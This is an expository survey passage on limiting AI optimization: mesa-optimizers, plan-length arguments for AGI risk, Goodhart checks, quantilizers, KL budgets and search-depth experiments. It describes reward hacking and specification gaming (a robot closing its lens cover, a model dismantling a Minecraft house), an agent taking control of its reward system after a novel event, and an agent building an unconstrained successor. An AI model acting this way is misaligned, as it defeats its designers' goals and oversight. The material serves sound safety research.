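The search discussed so far is one a programmer might write. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce such a search by itself, and that pressure for compact policies makes this more likely. They call a learned program that searches for good actions a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it the base optimizer.

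The simplest example is a maze with 10,000 forks along the way through, each a choice of left or right in no particular pattern. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze might take 2,000. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it may produce the general maze solver even though the system trains on only one maze.

How much a preference for short descriptions favors search depends on the task. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search adds nothing. Search also doesn't help with labeling random noise, because no policy can compress the labels. Hubinger and colleagues expect the strongest effect in tasks that vary greatly in their details but can be solved with one general strategy. For example, chess and Go have vast numbers of positions, but a tree search guided by heuristics plays well in all of them.

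They also give a small model of the trade-off. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) of these on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation arises, and divide the rest among the N situations. The total for each situation is then

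(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, so nearly all the effort goes into ready-made responses. With ten, the best choice is x = 5, and with 20 or more, x = 10, which puts all the effort into building the search. A developer who wants one compact system to handle many situations is therefore pushing towards a system that searches.

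Penalizing running time has the opposite effect, because it favors systems whose responses were worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each used once, so its size limits both how much it computes and how long its description is. Memory weakens this effect, because a system that stores intermediate results can spread a long search over many steps.

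A learned search may also pursue the wrong goal. In another of their examples, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nothing in training distinguishes the two goals. If "red" is easier to represent than "door", a limit on description length favours the mistaken goal.

Hubinger and colleagues offer these as hypotheses, deliberately giving theoretical considerations instead of experiments. Most training methods improve a network through small local changes, so they may never reach a search algorithm whose partial versions perform badly. Whether trained networks contain search algorithms is an experimental question, and researchers have tested it by, for example, looking for learned look-ahead in chess networks.

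### A random plan for an ambitious goal

If short programs can contain powerful searches, it matters what those searches tend to find. In 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gave a bleak answer in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*.

Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in an existing formal language, weighted by length. People know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as a fast-running emulation of a whole human brain. He argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

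He says that succeeding at such a task usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Plans are also more likely to succeed if they involve gathering resources and eliminating threats, whatever the goal is. People are made of usable matter, depend on resources such as air and water, and could build a rival AI, so they would be both a resource for such a plan and a threat to it. On this view, the danger comes from the task itself and would exist even if no agent wanted anything.

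The argument depends on a comparison of lengths that Bensinger doesn't make. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit in a plan's description halves the plan's probability. Suppose half of all plans that seize resources and remove threats succeed, compared with 1 in 100 other plans. If describing those steps takes 3 extra bits, the successful plans that include them outweigh the other successful plans by about 6 to 1. If it takes 10 extra bits, the other successful plans outweigh them by about 20 to 1. Nobody has estimated these numbers for a real goal.

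The short-program bound partly fills this gap. "Find the actions most likely to produce a working emulation and carry them out" is a short plan, and its search would lead to seizing resources even if nobody wrote that into the plan. Protecting people would take extra bits, because the plan would have to specify what to protect. But the plan can succeed only if its search finishes, which rules out exhaustive search. It needs a cleverer method, which has a longer description and could find different actions.

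The claim also covers only very ambitious goals. Most short plans for a modest goal, such as making coffee, would not kill anyone. A strict enough cap on plan length might exclude every plan for brain emulation. The thought experiment would then no longer apply, but the system would also be unable to do what its designers built it to do.

The step from random plans to real AI systems is weaker still. Bensinger believes that current machine learning is on course to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant people. But training starts with one particular network and changes it in small steps, often to match text that people wrote, and each part of this process makes some results more likely than others. One can still describe the outcome as a random draw, but the distribution may look nothing like one weighted by length.

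Bensinger replies in advance that training on human data doesn't produce "humans plus noise". A system can model people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud. An objector can point out that evolution is also a search process, yet it produced people, whose plans don't look like random draws. Bensinger attributes this to complicated machinery in the human brain, which developers would have to reproduce or replace with something else safe. The disagreement is therefore about what training favours, and it can't be resolved by looking at the length of a plan.

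Bensinger's argument is a good reason not to assume a plan is safe because it is short and successful, but it doesn't give a probability of disaster for any actual system. He also doubts that anyone could enforce a cap on planning. He considers it far beyond our current abilities to inspect an advanced AI system and verify that it has a particular planning horizon.

### Simple plans and overfitting

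Statisticians have good reasons to prefer simplicity. Suppose designers test policies in n independent trials, each scored from 0 to 1, and consider every policy with a description of at most k bits. By a standard argument, with probability at least 1−p, the measured average of each policy is within

√( [ (k+2) ln 2 + ln(1/p) ] / 2n )

of its true average. With 10,000 trials and p = 0.01, this margin is 0.06 for descriptions of up to 100 bits and 0.59 for descriptions of up to 10,000 bits. A good test result is therefore much stronger evidence for a short policy than for one picked from a huge set of long ones. People can also read and check a short plan more easily.

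This guarantee applies only to the score that the designers measured. A robot with its lens cover closed gets full marks in every trial and keeps getting them afterwards, so the problem is that the trials measured the wrong thing, not that the robot overfitted them.

Jeremy Gillen extends the comparison to faulty goals in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimizes it. Gillen likens a strange plan that exploits a loophole in a goal to an overfitted model. Engineers detect overfitting by testing the finished model on data they held back, called a validation set, and Gillen proposes doing the same with goals.

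To do this, designers describe what they want in many overlapping ways and show the optimizer only some of them. If the task is to put hot coffee on a desk within five minutes, the hidden checks might be that there are no loud noises in the house, its energy use stays normal, and the same number of people remain in it. A plan that passes these checks without having been optimized for them is less likely to exploit a loophole. For the robot, designers could reward a clean camera image and secretly check whether the bin got heavier.

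Gillen acknowledges that designers could spoil the test by revising the goal until some plan passes, and that an optimizer that knows about the checks may treat them as an obstacle. He proposes giving the agent a conditional goal, which is to pursue the stated goal if it is correctly specified and otherwise shut down. The agent would judge the specification by working out what plan it would produce for the stated goal alone and whether that plan passes the hidden checks. This works only if the agent can run the test without the simulated planner learning that it is in one, and if the agent has no incentive to rig the result. Gillen warns that specifying such a belief inside an advanced system could be very difficult.

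A reader of *Detect Goodhart and shut down* objected that a clever solution and an exploited loophole differ only in whether people like the result, so a test that blocks one will block the other. Gillen answered that the difference is real, because a loophole exploits a gap between the stated goal and the actual one, which information about the actual goal can reveal. This seems right when the hidden checks describe what people want, but the objection still holds if they describe only what designers expect a solution to look like.

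The comparison with overfitting doesn't show that simple plans are safe, because a plan to seize the reward may be simple too. The one in the seize-control example took three steps. Another reader described Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, taking apart somebody's house in the game Minecraft after being asked to collect wood. That plan is easy to describe and check, and a complexity penalty would probably favour it over walking to the forest for wood.

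Developers could also favour plans that tolerate small errors. If a five-step plan to seize the reward fails whenever any step goes wrong, random errors during training would make the plan less attractive. But a capable optimizer might find a version that corrects its own errors, and some tasks developers want done have no plan that is both simple and reliable.

### Players that cannot count to N

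The most favourable results for caps come from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If they play N rounds and both know N, both will defect in the last round, because doing so has no later consequences. Defecting in the round before then can't change what happens in the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

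Game theorists often model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton. The automaton has a fixed number of states, each state prescribes an action, and the other player's action determines which state comes next. "Grim trigger" is a two-state automaton that cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects.

Against grim trigger, a player gains only by cooperating for N−1 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns one extra point. Defecting a round earlier earns 4 + 1 over the last two rounds, while cooperating earns 3 + 3. To defect only in round N, an automaton needs N states, one for each round. Its opponent cooperates every time, so if the automaton ever returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop and never defect.

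If both players have at least two states but fewer states than the game has rounds, cooperation in every round is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by switching strategies. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives this condition and traces it to game theorist Abraham Neyman's 1985 work. In a game of 100 rounds, this simple pair of strategies is an equilibrium if the players have 99 states, but not if they have 100.

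Players can still cooperate under much looser caps if they use more elaborate strategies. According to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, for any whole number k and a large enough number of rounds N, players with between N^(1/k) and N^k states have an equilibrium that comes within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. If a million rounds are enough for the theorem to apply, the range for k = 3 is 100 to 10^18 states.

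Such players have more than enough states to count to N, so the strategies use those states for another task. Rubinstein (2021) explains in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* that the players begin with a string of moves that serves as a password. Remembering it uses up the capacity they would need to recognise the end of the game. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) use a similar device, which Yue and Mengrui call a "business card game" in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. The players exchange random sequences, cooperate for a while, and then prove to each other that they still remember the sequences. If either deviates, the other defects from then on.

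With enough states, a player can both remember the password and count. *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis found that if both players have at least 2^(N−1) states, constant defection is the only equilibrium.

| States available to each player | Result in a game of N rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only constant defection |
| 2 to N−1 | Grim trigger sustains full cooperation |
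| N^(1/k) to N^k, for large N | Average payoff can come within 1/k of full cooperation |
| 2^(N−1) or more | Only constant defection |

In general, the cap has to grow more slowly than exponentially with N. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves that capping one of the two players in this way is enough, as long as both have at least N states. That matters if only some systems are subject to a cap. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes an equilibrium in which using memory lowers one player's payoff but not the other's. The first player copies its opponent's previous move, and the second cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over 100 rounds with the payoffs above, the first player averages 2.97 points and the second 3.01, so the second exploits the first only slightly.

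These results concern limits on memory, which is different from description length. "Cooperate until round N, then defect" is a program of constant length plus the bits needed to write N, which is 10 bits for a game of 1,000 rounds. An automaton needs 1,000 states to follow the same rule. A cap on description length tight enough to exclude this program would exclude almost everything else too, unless N were a number with no short description. Muhammad and Joseph (2026) note in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* that Megiddo and Wigderson extended the cooperative result in 1986 to Turing machines of restricted size, which are closer to ordinary programs.

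Penalizing complexity has a different effect from capping it. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players in an endless game who want the highest average payoff and, among equally good automata, prefer the one with the fewest states. Two grim triggers cooperate forever and never use their punishment states, so each player has a reason to delete that state. The opponent can then defect without being punished. Rubinstein proves that if players may replace their automata at any point in the game, cooperation can't last, although they can still take turns exploiting each other.

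Muhammad and Joseph calculate how large a penalty per state cooperation can survive if players choose their automata only once, at the start. Cooperation survives if the players begin by defecting together, because this uses their punishment states. With the payoffs above, it survives penalties of up to half a point per state per round. If players can reconsider later, any penalty destroys it. A developer who penalizes complexity could lose safeguards in the same way, because a rule for rare emergencies looks like wasted capacity until an emergency happens.

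The results for capped players depend on the fact that, in this game, exploiting a cooperative partner takes more states than cooperating. The robot with the camera reward, by contrast, needs less memory to close the lens cover than to clean. The password strategies are also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises them for achieving cooperation by using up the machine's capacity on a pattern so complex that noise breaks it. One misread move can put the two automata at different points in the pattern, and each may then punish the other for following it correctly.

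## Limiting how far a policy may depart from a trusted one

A cap on description length treats a familiar routine and a strange one alike if their shortest programs are equally long. Another kind of limit restricts how far the optimizer may move from a base policy that people already trust, such as the habits of experienced cleaners. Developers use this method when they train language models. They first train a model to imitate human text, then reward it for good answers while penalizing it for departing too far from how it behaved after the first step.

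### Paying for each departure

Ortega and Braun developed a general theory of such limits in papers from 2011 and 2013. Their agent starts with a base policy p₀ and pays for every change to it. In the notation of *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), slightly simplified, the agent chooses the policy p that maximizes

(average of U(a) under p) − KL(p‖p₀)/β

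U(a) is the reward for option a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p departs from p₀:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a)/p₀(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as p favours options that p₀ rarely takes. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The agent loses 1/β points of reward for each nat. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes β as an exchange rate between information and reward.

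The best policy has a simple form:

p(a) = p₀(a) × e^(βU(a)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p* is this policy, the agent's objective equals (ln Z − KL(p‖p*))/β. KL divergence is never negative, so the agent does best when p equals p*. At β = 0, the agent follows the base policy. In the limit as β grows, it always takes the highest-scoring option among those the base policy ever takes.

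Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans honestly on 999 nights out of 1,000 and tips the bin on the remaining night. The proxy reward is 2 points for a night of honest cleaning and 12 for a night when the robot tips the bin.

| Price of one nat | Chance of tipping the bin | Nats spent | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1.2% | 0.02 | 12 |
| 2 points | 13% | 0.5 | 129 |
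| 1 point | 96% | 6.4 | 957 |
| 0.5 points | over 99.99% | 6.9 | 1,000 |

The last column shows how the penalty for departing from the base policy also limits search. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) notes that an agent can follow this policy exactly without evaluating every option, for example by drawing options from the base policy and accepting each with probability e^(β(U(a)−12)), where 12 is the highest reward available. The smaller the penalty, the more options the agent rejects before it accepts one.

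The robot's behaviour changes abruptly between penalties of 2 points and 1 point per nat. Making the hack certain takes ln 1,000, or 6.9, nats of divergence from the trusted policy and gains 10 points, so the hack becomes worthwhile when the penalty falls below about 1.4 points per nat. To set a safe penalty, a designer therefore has to know how much reward the hack earns, just as a designer who caps the planning horizon has to know how many steps the hack takes. A fixed KL budget avoids this problem because it limits the divergence however large the reward is.

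### Short names for familiar things

A KL budget caps description length relative to the base policy, rather than in absolute terms. An efficient code gives common options short codewords and rare options long ones. If the base policy takes option a with probability p₀(a), the codeword for a has about log₂(1/p₀(a)) bits. An option that the base policy takes half the time gets a 1-bit codeword, and one that it takes once in 1,000 times gets a 10-bit codeword.

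An agent that always takes option a diverges from the base policy by ln(1/p₀(a)) nats, which, converted to bits, equals the length of the option's name. So with a budget of 10 bits, an agent can commit to any option whose name is at most 10 bits long. Honest cleaning may need a long program, but its name is very short if the base policy already cleans honestly.

The cap on description complexity, K, is a special case of the KL budget. Suppose the base policy writes programs at random, so that an n-bit program has probability 2^(−n). Each program is then its own shortest description, and the KL budget limits program length.

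### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a stricter limit in 2015. Her quantilizer ranks the base policy's options by reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it discards 99 percent of the base policy's probability and scales up the rest a hundredfold, so no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes this bound as Q(a) ≤ p₀(a)/q, where Q is the quantilizer's policy and p₀ is the base policy.

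Multiplying both sides by each option's harm and summing over the options gives Taylor's guarantee that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The guarantee holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm earns more reward.

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it with probability at most 1 in 10,000, even if the disaster scores higher than anything else, in which case an unrestricted optimizer would cause it every time. But for a system that acts often, 1 in 10,000 is not negligible. Over 10,000 decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for the base policy.

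A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection, because it restricts only the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities. This quantilizer's divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent restricted only by a 4.6-nat limit could cause the one-in-a-million disaster with a probability of 38 percent. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent could be certain to take an action that the base policy would take with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 (e^10 is 22,026). With 20 nats, that probability could be as low as 1 in 485 million.

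The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on whether it ranks whole plans or single actions. Suppose a disaster takes three steps in a row, and the base policy takes each with probability 1 in 100. The base policy then completes all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks whole plans does so in at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. One that ranks single actions can complete the disaster every time, if each step has the highest score when it is chosen. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, and when the base policy's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected reward.

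A common objection to satisficers is that an agent looking for a good enough result might build an unrestricted optimizer to get it. Taylor's limit addresses this because a quantilizer will rarely build such an optimizer if the base policy almost never does.

Carey's *When to use quantilization* examines when the guarantee holds. He treats true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, and assumes that the demonstrators, whose behaviour supplies the base policy, do reasonably well on the hidden part on average. He reasons that teachers may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the hidden part can only lower performance, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it can raise performance without limit but lower it only so far, either plain imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it has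 no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Hidden benefits matter because they can cancel out rare hidden damage in the average. Suppose 99 out of 100 actions that cleaners take have a hidden benefit worth 1 point, such as spotting a leak, and the remaining one does 99 points of hidden damage. The average hidden effect is zero, so the cleaners look harmless. If the damaging actions also score highest on the proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes only those actions and loses 99 hidden points each time.

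Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right, although its real task was to reach a finish line as fast as possible. Another rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the third was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the full optimizer exploited the faulty reward and performed worse than the quantilizers. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey suggests that the practical versions may lose some of that guarantee because they learn from a limited sample of human play and only approximate the ideal quantilizer.

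### When the trusted policy is an imitation

These guarantees compare the optimizer with its base policy, which for a language model is a model of what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an optimizer has a limit on its KL divergence from an imitation of trusted people.

Training an imitator makes it assign reasonable probability to whatever people do, but does not force it to assign zero probability to what they never do. Suppose trusted people never press a certain red button, and the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to pressing it. The imitator is still a good one, since KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats. An agent that presses the button with that same probability has zero divergence from the imitator, but infinite divergence from the people, because they never press it.

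The main theorem shows how much freedom this gives an optimizer. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, called a Solomonoff inductor, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), and programs that predict the observed behaviour well gain weight. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

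1. Choose an event E that has never happened, such as the date reaching 1 January 2050. For every program that might describe people, write a twin that behaves identically until E happens. From then on, the twin searches for a policy whose expected score on the goal exceeds some target v, and follows it.
2. The twin needs extra code for the goal, the event, the target and the search. Call the extra length Δ. The twin's starting weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
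3. Until E happens, the program and its twin make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. Taken together, the twins therefore keep at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight.
5. When E happens, the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the twins' policy gives it. The divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits.

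In symbols, for any target v below the best achievable value, some policy π earns more than v after E and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d bits

Here ξ is the imitator, U is the goal, h is the history so far, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to that history. The constant d covers the code for the search and a few other instructions. Multiplying the bound by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to nats. The paper's printed formula divides by log 2 where, according to the proof, it should multiply, which makes the bound in nats looser but still valid.

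The third term is usually small. The search uses the product v·ξ(h) to determine when to stop, and the designer of the twin can choose v to make this product a round number. If the imitator assigned the history a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), the exponent takes about 30 bits to write down, and fewer than 20 more bits bring v to within 1 percent of the best achievable value.

The first term appears because a good policy for a simple goal has a short program. For an agent that adds up its rewards, K(U) is very small. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that can secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of the system that issues it. By the theorem, such an agent can take control within a modest budget, even if the people it imitates never would.

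The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. Records of behaviour from before 2050 can't rule out that people will behave differently from 2050 on. More data does rule out events that have already happened, so the simplest remaining new event becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after a billion steps, the arrival of step 10^100 is still a new event, and it takes only a few symbols to describe. An agent can imitate people until a suitable event occurs, using almost none of its budget for departing from the trusted policy, and then use the rest.

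For example, if the goal takes 100 bits, the event 50, the target 50 and the constant 200, the total is 400 bits, or 277 nats. A lifetime budget of 10 nats would exclude this policy, although the bound doesn't rule out equally harmful policies that depart less from the trusted one. A budget that grows by 0.01 nats per action would stop excluding it after about 28,000 actions. A limit on departure per step therefore becomes weaker as the agent's plans get longer.

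The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The imitator is also uncomputable, and no real language model lists programs and their twins. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealization by arguing that a Solomonoff inductor is an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, so developers should worry if an optimizer can exploit its caution.

They also show that limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets an agent move one percentage point of probability to any act, including one that the base policy never takes. Any finite limit on KL divergence rules out acts that are impossible under the base policy.

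### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

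The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each token's divergence from Mixtral. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

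The agents allowed 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's reply tended to be empty too, and the rating model scored that as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty lines also use few tokens, so the agents could fit more of these replies into one conversation, and they even switched from double to single spacing to make more room. Ten nats were not enough to force silence every time, but the agents with that limit used almost all of it trying, with moderate success.

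Most of the divergence came at the start. Once a conversation contained several empty lines, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. The policy in the theorem also diverges mostly when it switches to a new pattern, and continuing the pattern adds almost nothing. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations and kept the same total budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token had halved.

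GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher was better. It chose the 20-nat agent over plain Mixtral in 11.3 percent of comparisons, and the 10-nat agent over Mixtral in 15.3 percent. It also rated Mixtral's teaching as more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent's 96 percent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within its budget relative to Mixtral while departing from real teachers by more than 10 nats. This is a guess, because nobody counted such conversations in Mixtral's training data. Web text also includes blank templates and broken transcripts, which could make runs of empty lines more common than in real classrooms.

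The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than being the best policy for this reward. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and they consider both it and their training too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes. The experiment does show an optimizer pushing an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, though the harm in this case was only that the teacher was rude.

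A reader of the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested measuring divergence at several scales, for example by also comparing summaries of whole conversations. A transcript of empty lines looks normal from one token to the next but probably has a strange summary. The reader noted that someone would have to test whether the summaries also have low probability.

### An imitator that asks for help

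Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator instead of changing the budget. They would use one that Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2022, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives sweeping a probability of 0.7 and mopping 0.3, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator then sweeps with probability 0.7 and mops with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person what to do instead of acting.

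If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator therefore also stays within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never press the red button, the imitator gives pressing it zero probability, and an agent held to any finite limit will never press it either. The guarantee doesn't rule out harmful acts that the person takes rarely, because an agent within the 10-nat limit can still take a 1-in-22,000 act with certainty.

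The set of hypotheses has to be very inclusive for this to work. It includes a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. To be 99 percent sure that the set always includes the correct hypothesis, the designer has to choose an α below 0.01 times that hypothesis's starting weight. If describing the person takes 1,000 bits, the starting weight is 2^(−1,000). A set this large contains many hypotheses that disagree, which leads to more requests for help.

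The imitator asks less often as it learns. In the 2022 design, the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step provably add up to a finite number over infinite time. But a probability that falls as t^(−0.4), where t is the number of steps so far, satisfies this condition and would mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far a system can surpass people. They describe their proposal as a route to decent superhuman performance, not the best possible. It has no practical implementation yet because nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless someone can show that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

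### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also has an agent hand control to a trusted person, but it does not extend the KL method. The agent has no KL budget and maximizes reward at almost every step. Ebtekar and Cohen describe their work as closest to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), in which an agent maximizes the worst-case reward over a set of world models.

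The new agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it expects more of the same in familiar situations. In a new situation, it can't rule out that −L will follow. If the agent assigns probability ε to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L+1)ε. When the expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted AI policy, takes over. With L = 999, an ε of 0.2 percent is enough for the mentor to take over.

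An open-minded Bayesian can't rule out any outcome after a simple, unprecedented event. This weakened the KL budget because the optimizer could exploit uncertainty about people. This design instead uses uncertainty about the world to make the optimizer stop. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the optimizing part of the agent never causes event E before a mentor has caused it.

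This protection works best against simple events. Each additional bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles the required L, so a 1,000-bit catastrophe requires an L above 2^1,000. A large L makes the agent more cautious and weakens its performance guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps, but their bound on the total squared shortfall over T steps includes a term of 6(L+1)² × T^(2/3). With L at one million, this term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until T reaches about 2 × 10^38 steps. Real performance could be much better than the bound, but nobody has built the agent, which is uncomputable in its exact form.

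The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If a result can be described briefly but requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never be allowed to achieve it. A reader raised a similar concern about the 2020 design in a comment on a post by michaelcohen, citing the author's warning that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen identify another weakness, which would remain even if mentors stepped in at the right moments. The agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

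## Experiments that restrict search depth in games and control tasks

Search depth is one of the easier limits to test, because in many game-playing programs it is a single number that researchers can change. In theory, an agent with a perfect value function needs to search only one step ahead. Real value functions contain errors, and a deeper search can correct some of them, so researchers need experiments to measure how much skill an agent loses with a short search.

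### Cutting MuZero's search short

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) restricts search depth in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of the game it plays and uses it to predict the results of actions. MuZero also has a policy, which suggests promising actions, and a value function, which estimates future reward. Before each action, it runs a fixed number of simulations, 50 in most of these experiments. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions until it reaches one that no earlier simulation has tried, and the value function then estimates the reward to expect from there. MuZero favours the action that the most simulations started with. Training adjusts the policy to match these choices, so later searches start from better suggestions.

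Search can help MuZero by producing the choices that the policy learns to imitate, by leading the agent into different situations during training, and by picking the actions when the finished agent plays. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and the control of a simulated pendulum, cheetah and human figure. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0 and the full version of MuZero gets 100.

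| Where the agent used deep search | Median score over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead during training) | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To produce the choices that the policy imitates | 68.5 |
| For both purposes in training, but not when tested | 90.3 |
| Everywhere | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In six of the tasks, agents that had trained with search and then played without it scored between 88 and 100. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot. In Go, the share of games won against a program of strong amateur standard fell from 72 to 40 percent. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum upright and balance it, the score fell by two-thirds.

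The researchers then capped the depth of the simulations at 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps during training, kept the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting policies without search. In most tasks the cap made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents that had searched only two steps ahead did reasonably well. Deeper search still almost always produced a better policy in Go (the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96), and the correlation was weaker in Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, at between 0.5 and 0.6. In the simplified Pacman, deeper search made the policy worse.

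Such short searches probably worked because the value function still counted rewards beyond the depth limit. In Ms. Pacman, the discount factor was 0.995, so an agent with a search depth of 2 still had a discount horizon of 200 steps. The Go program did not discount later rewards. The experiment limited search depth but did not shorten the planning horizon, so it provides no evidence that a short-sighted agent would play well.

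The amount of search mattered more consistently than its depth. In every task, agents that ran more simulations per action during training scored higher, up to a point. Beyond that point, more simulations lowered the score in many tasks. But an agent could learn well with very few simulations, such as two per action in Ms. Pacman.

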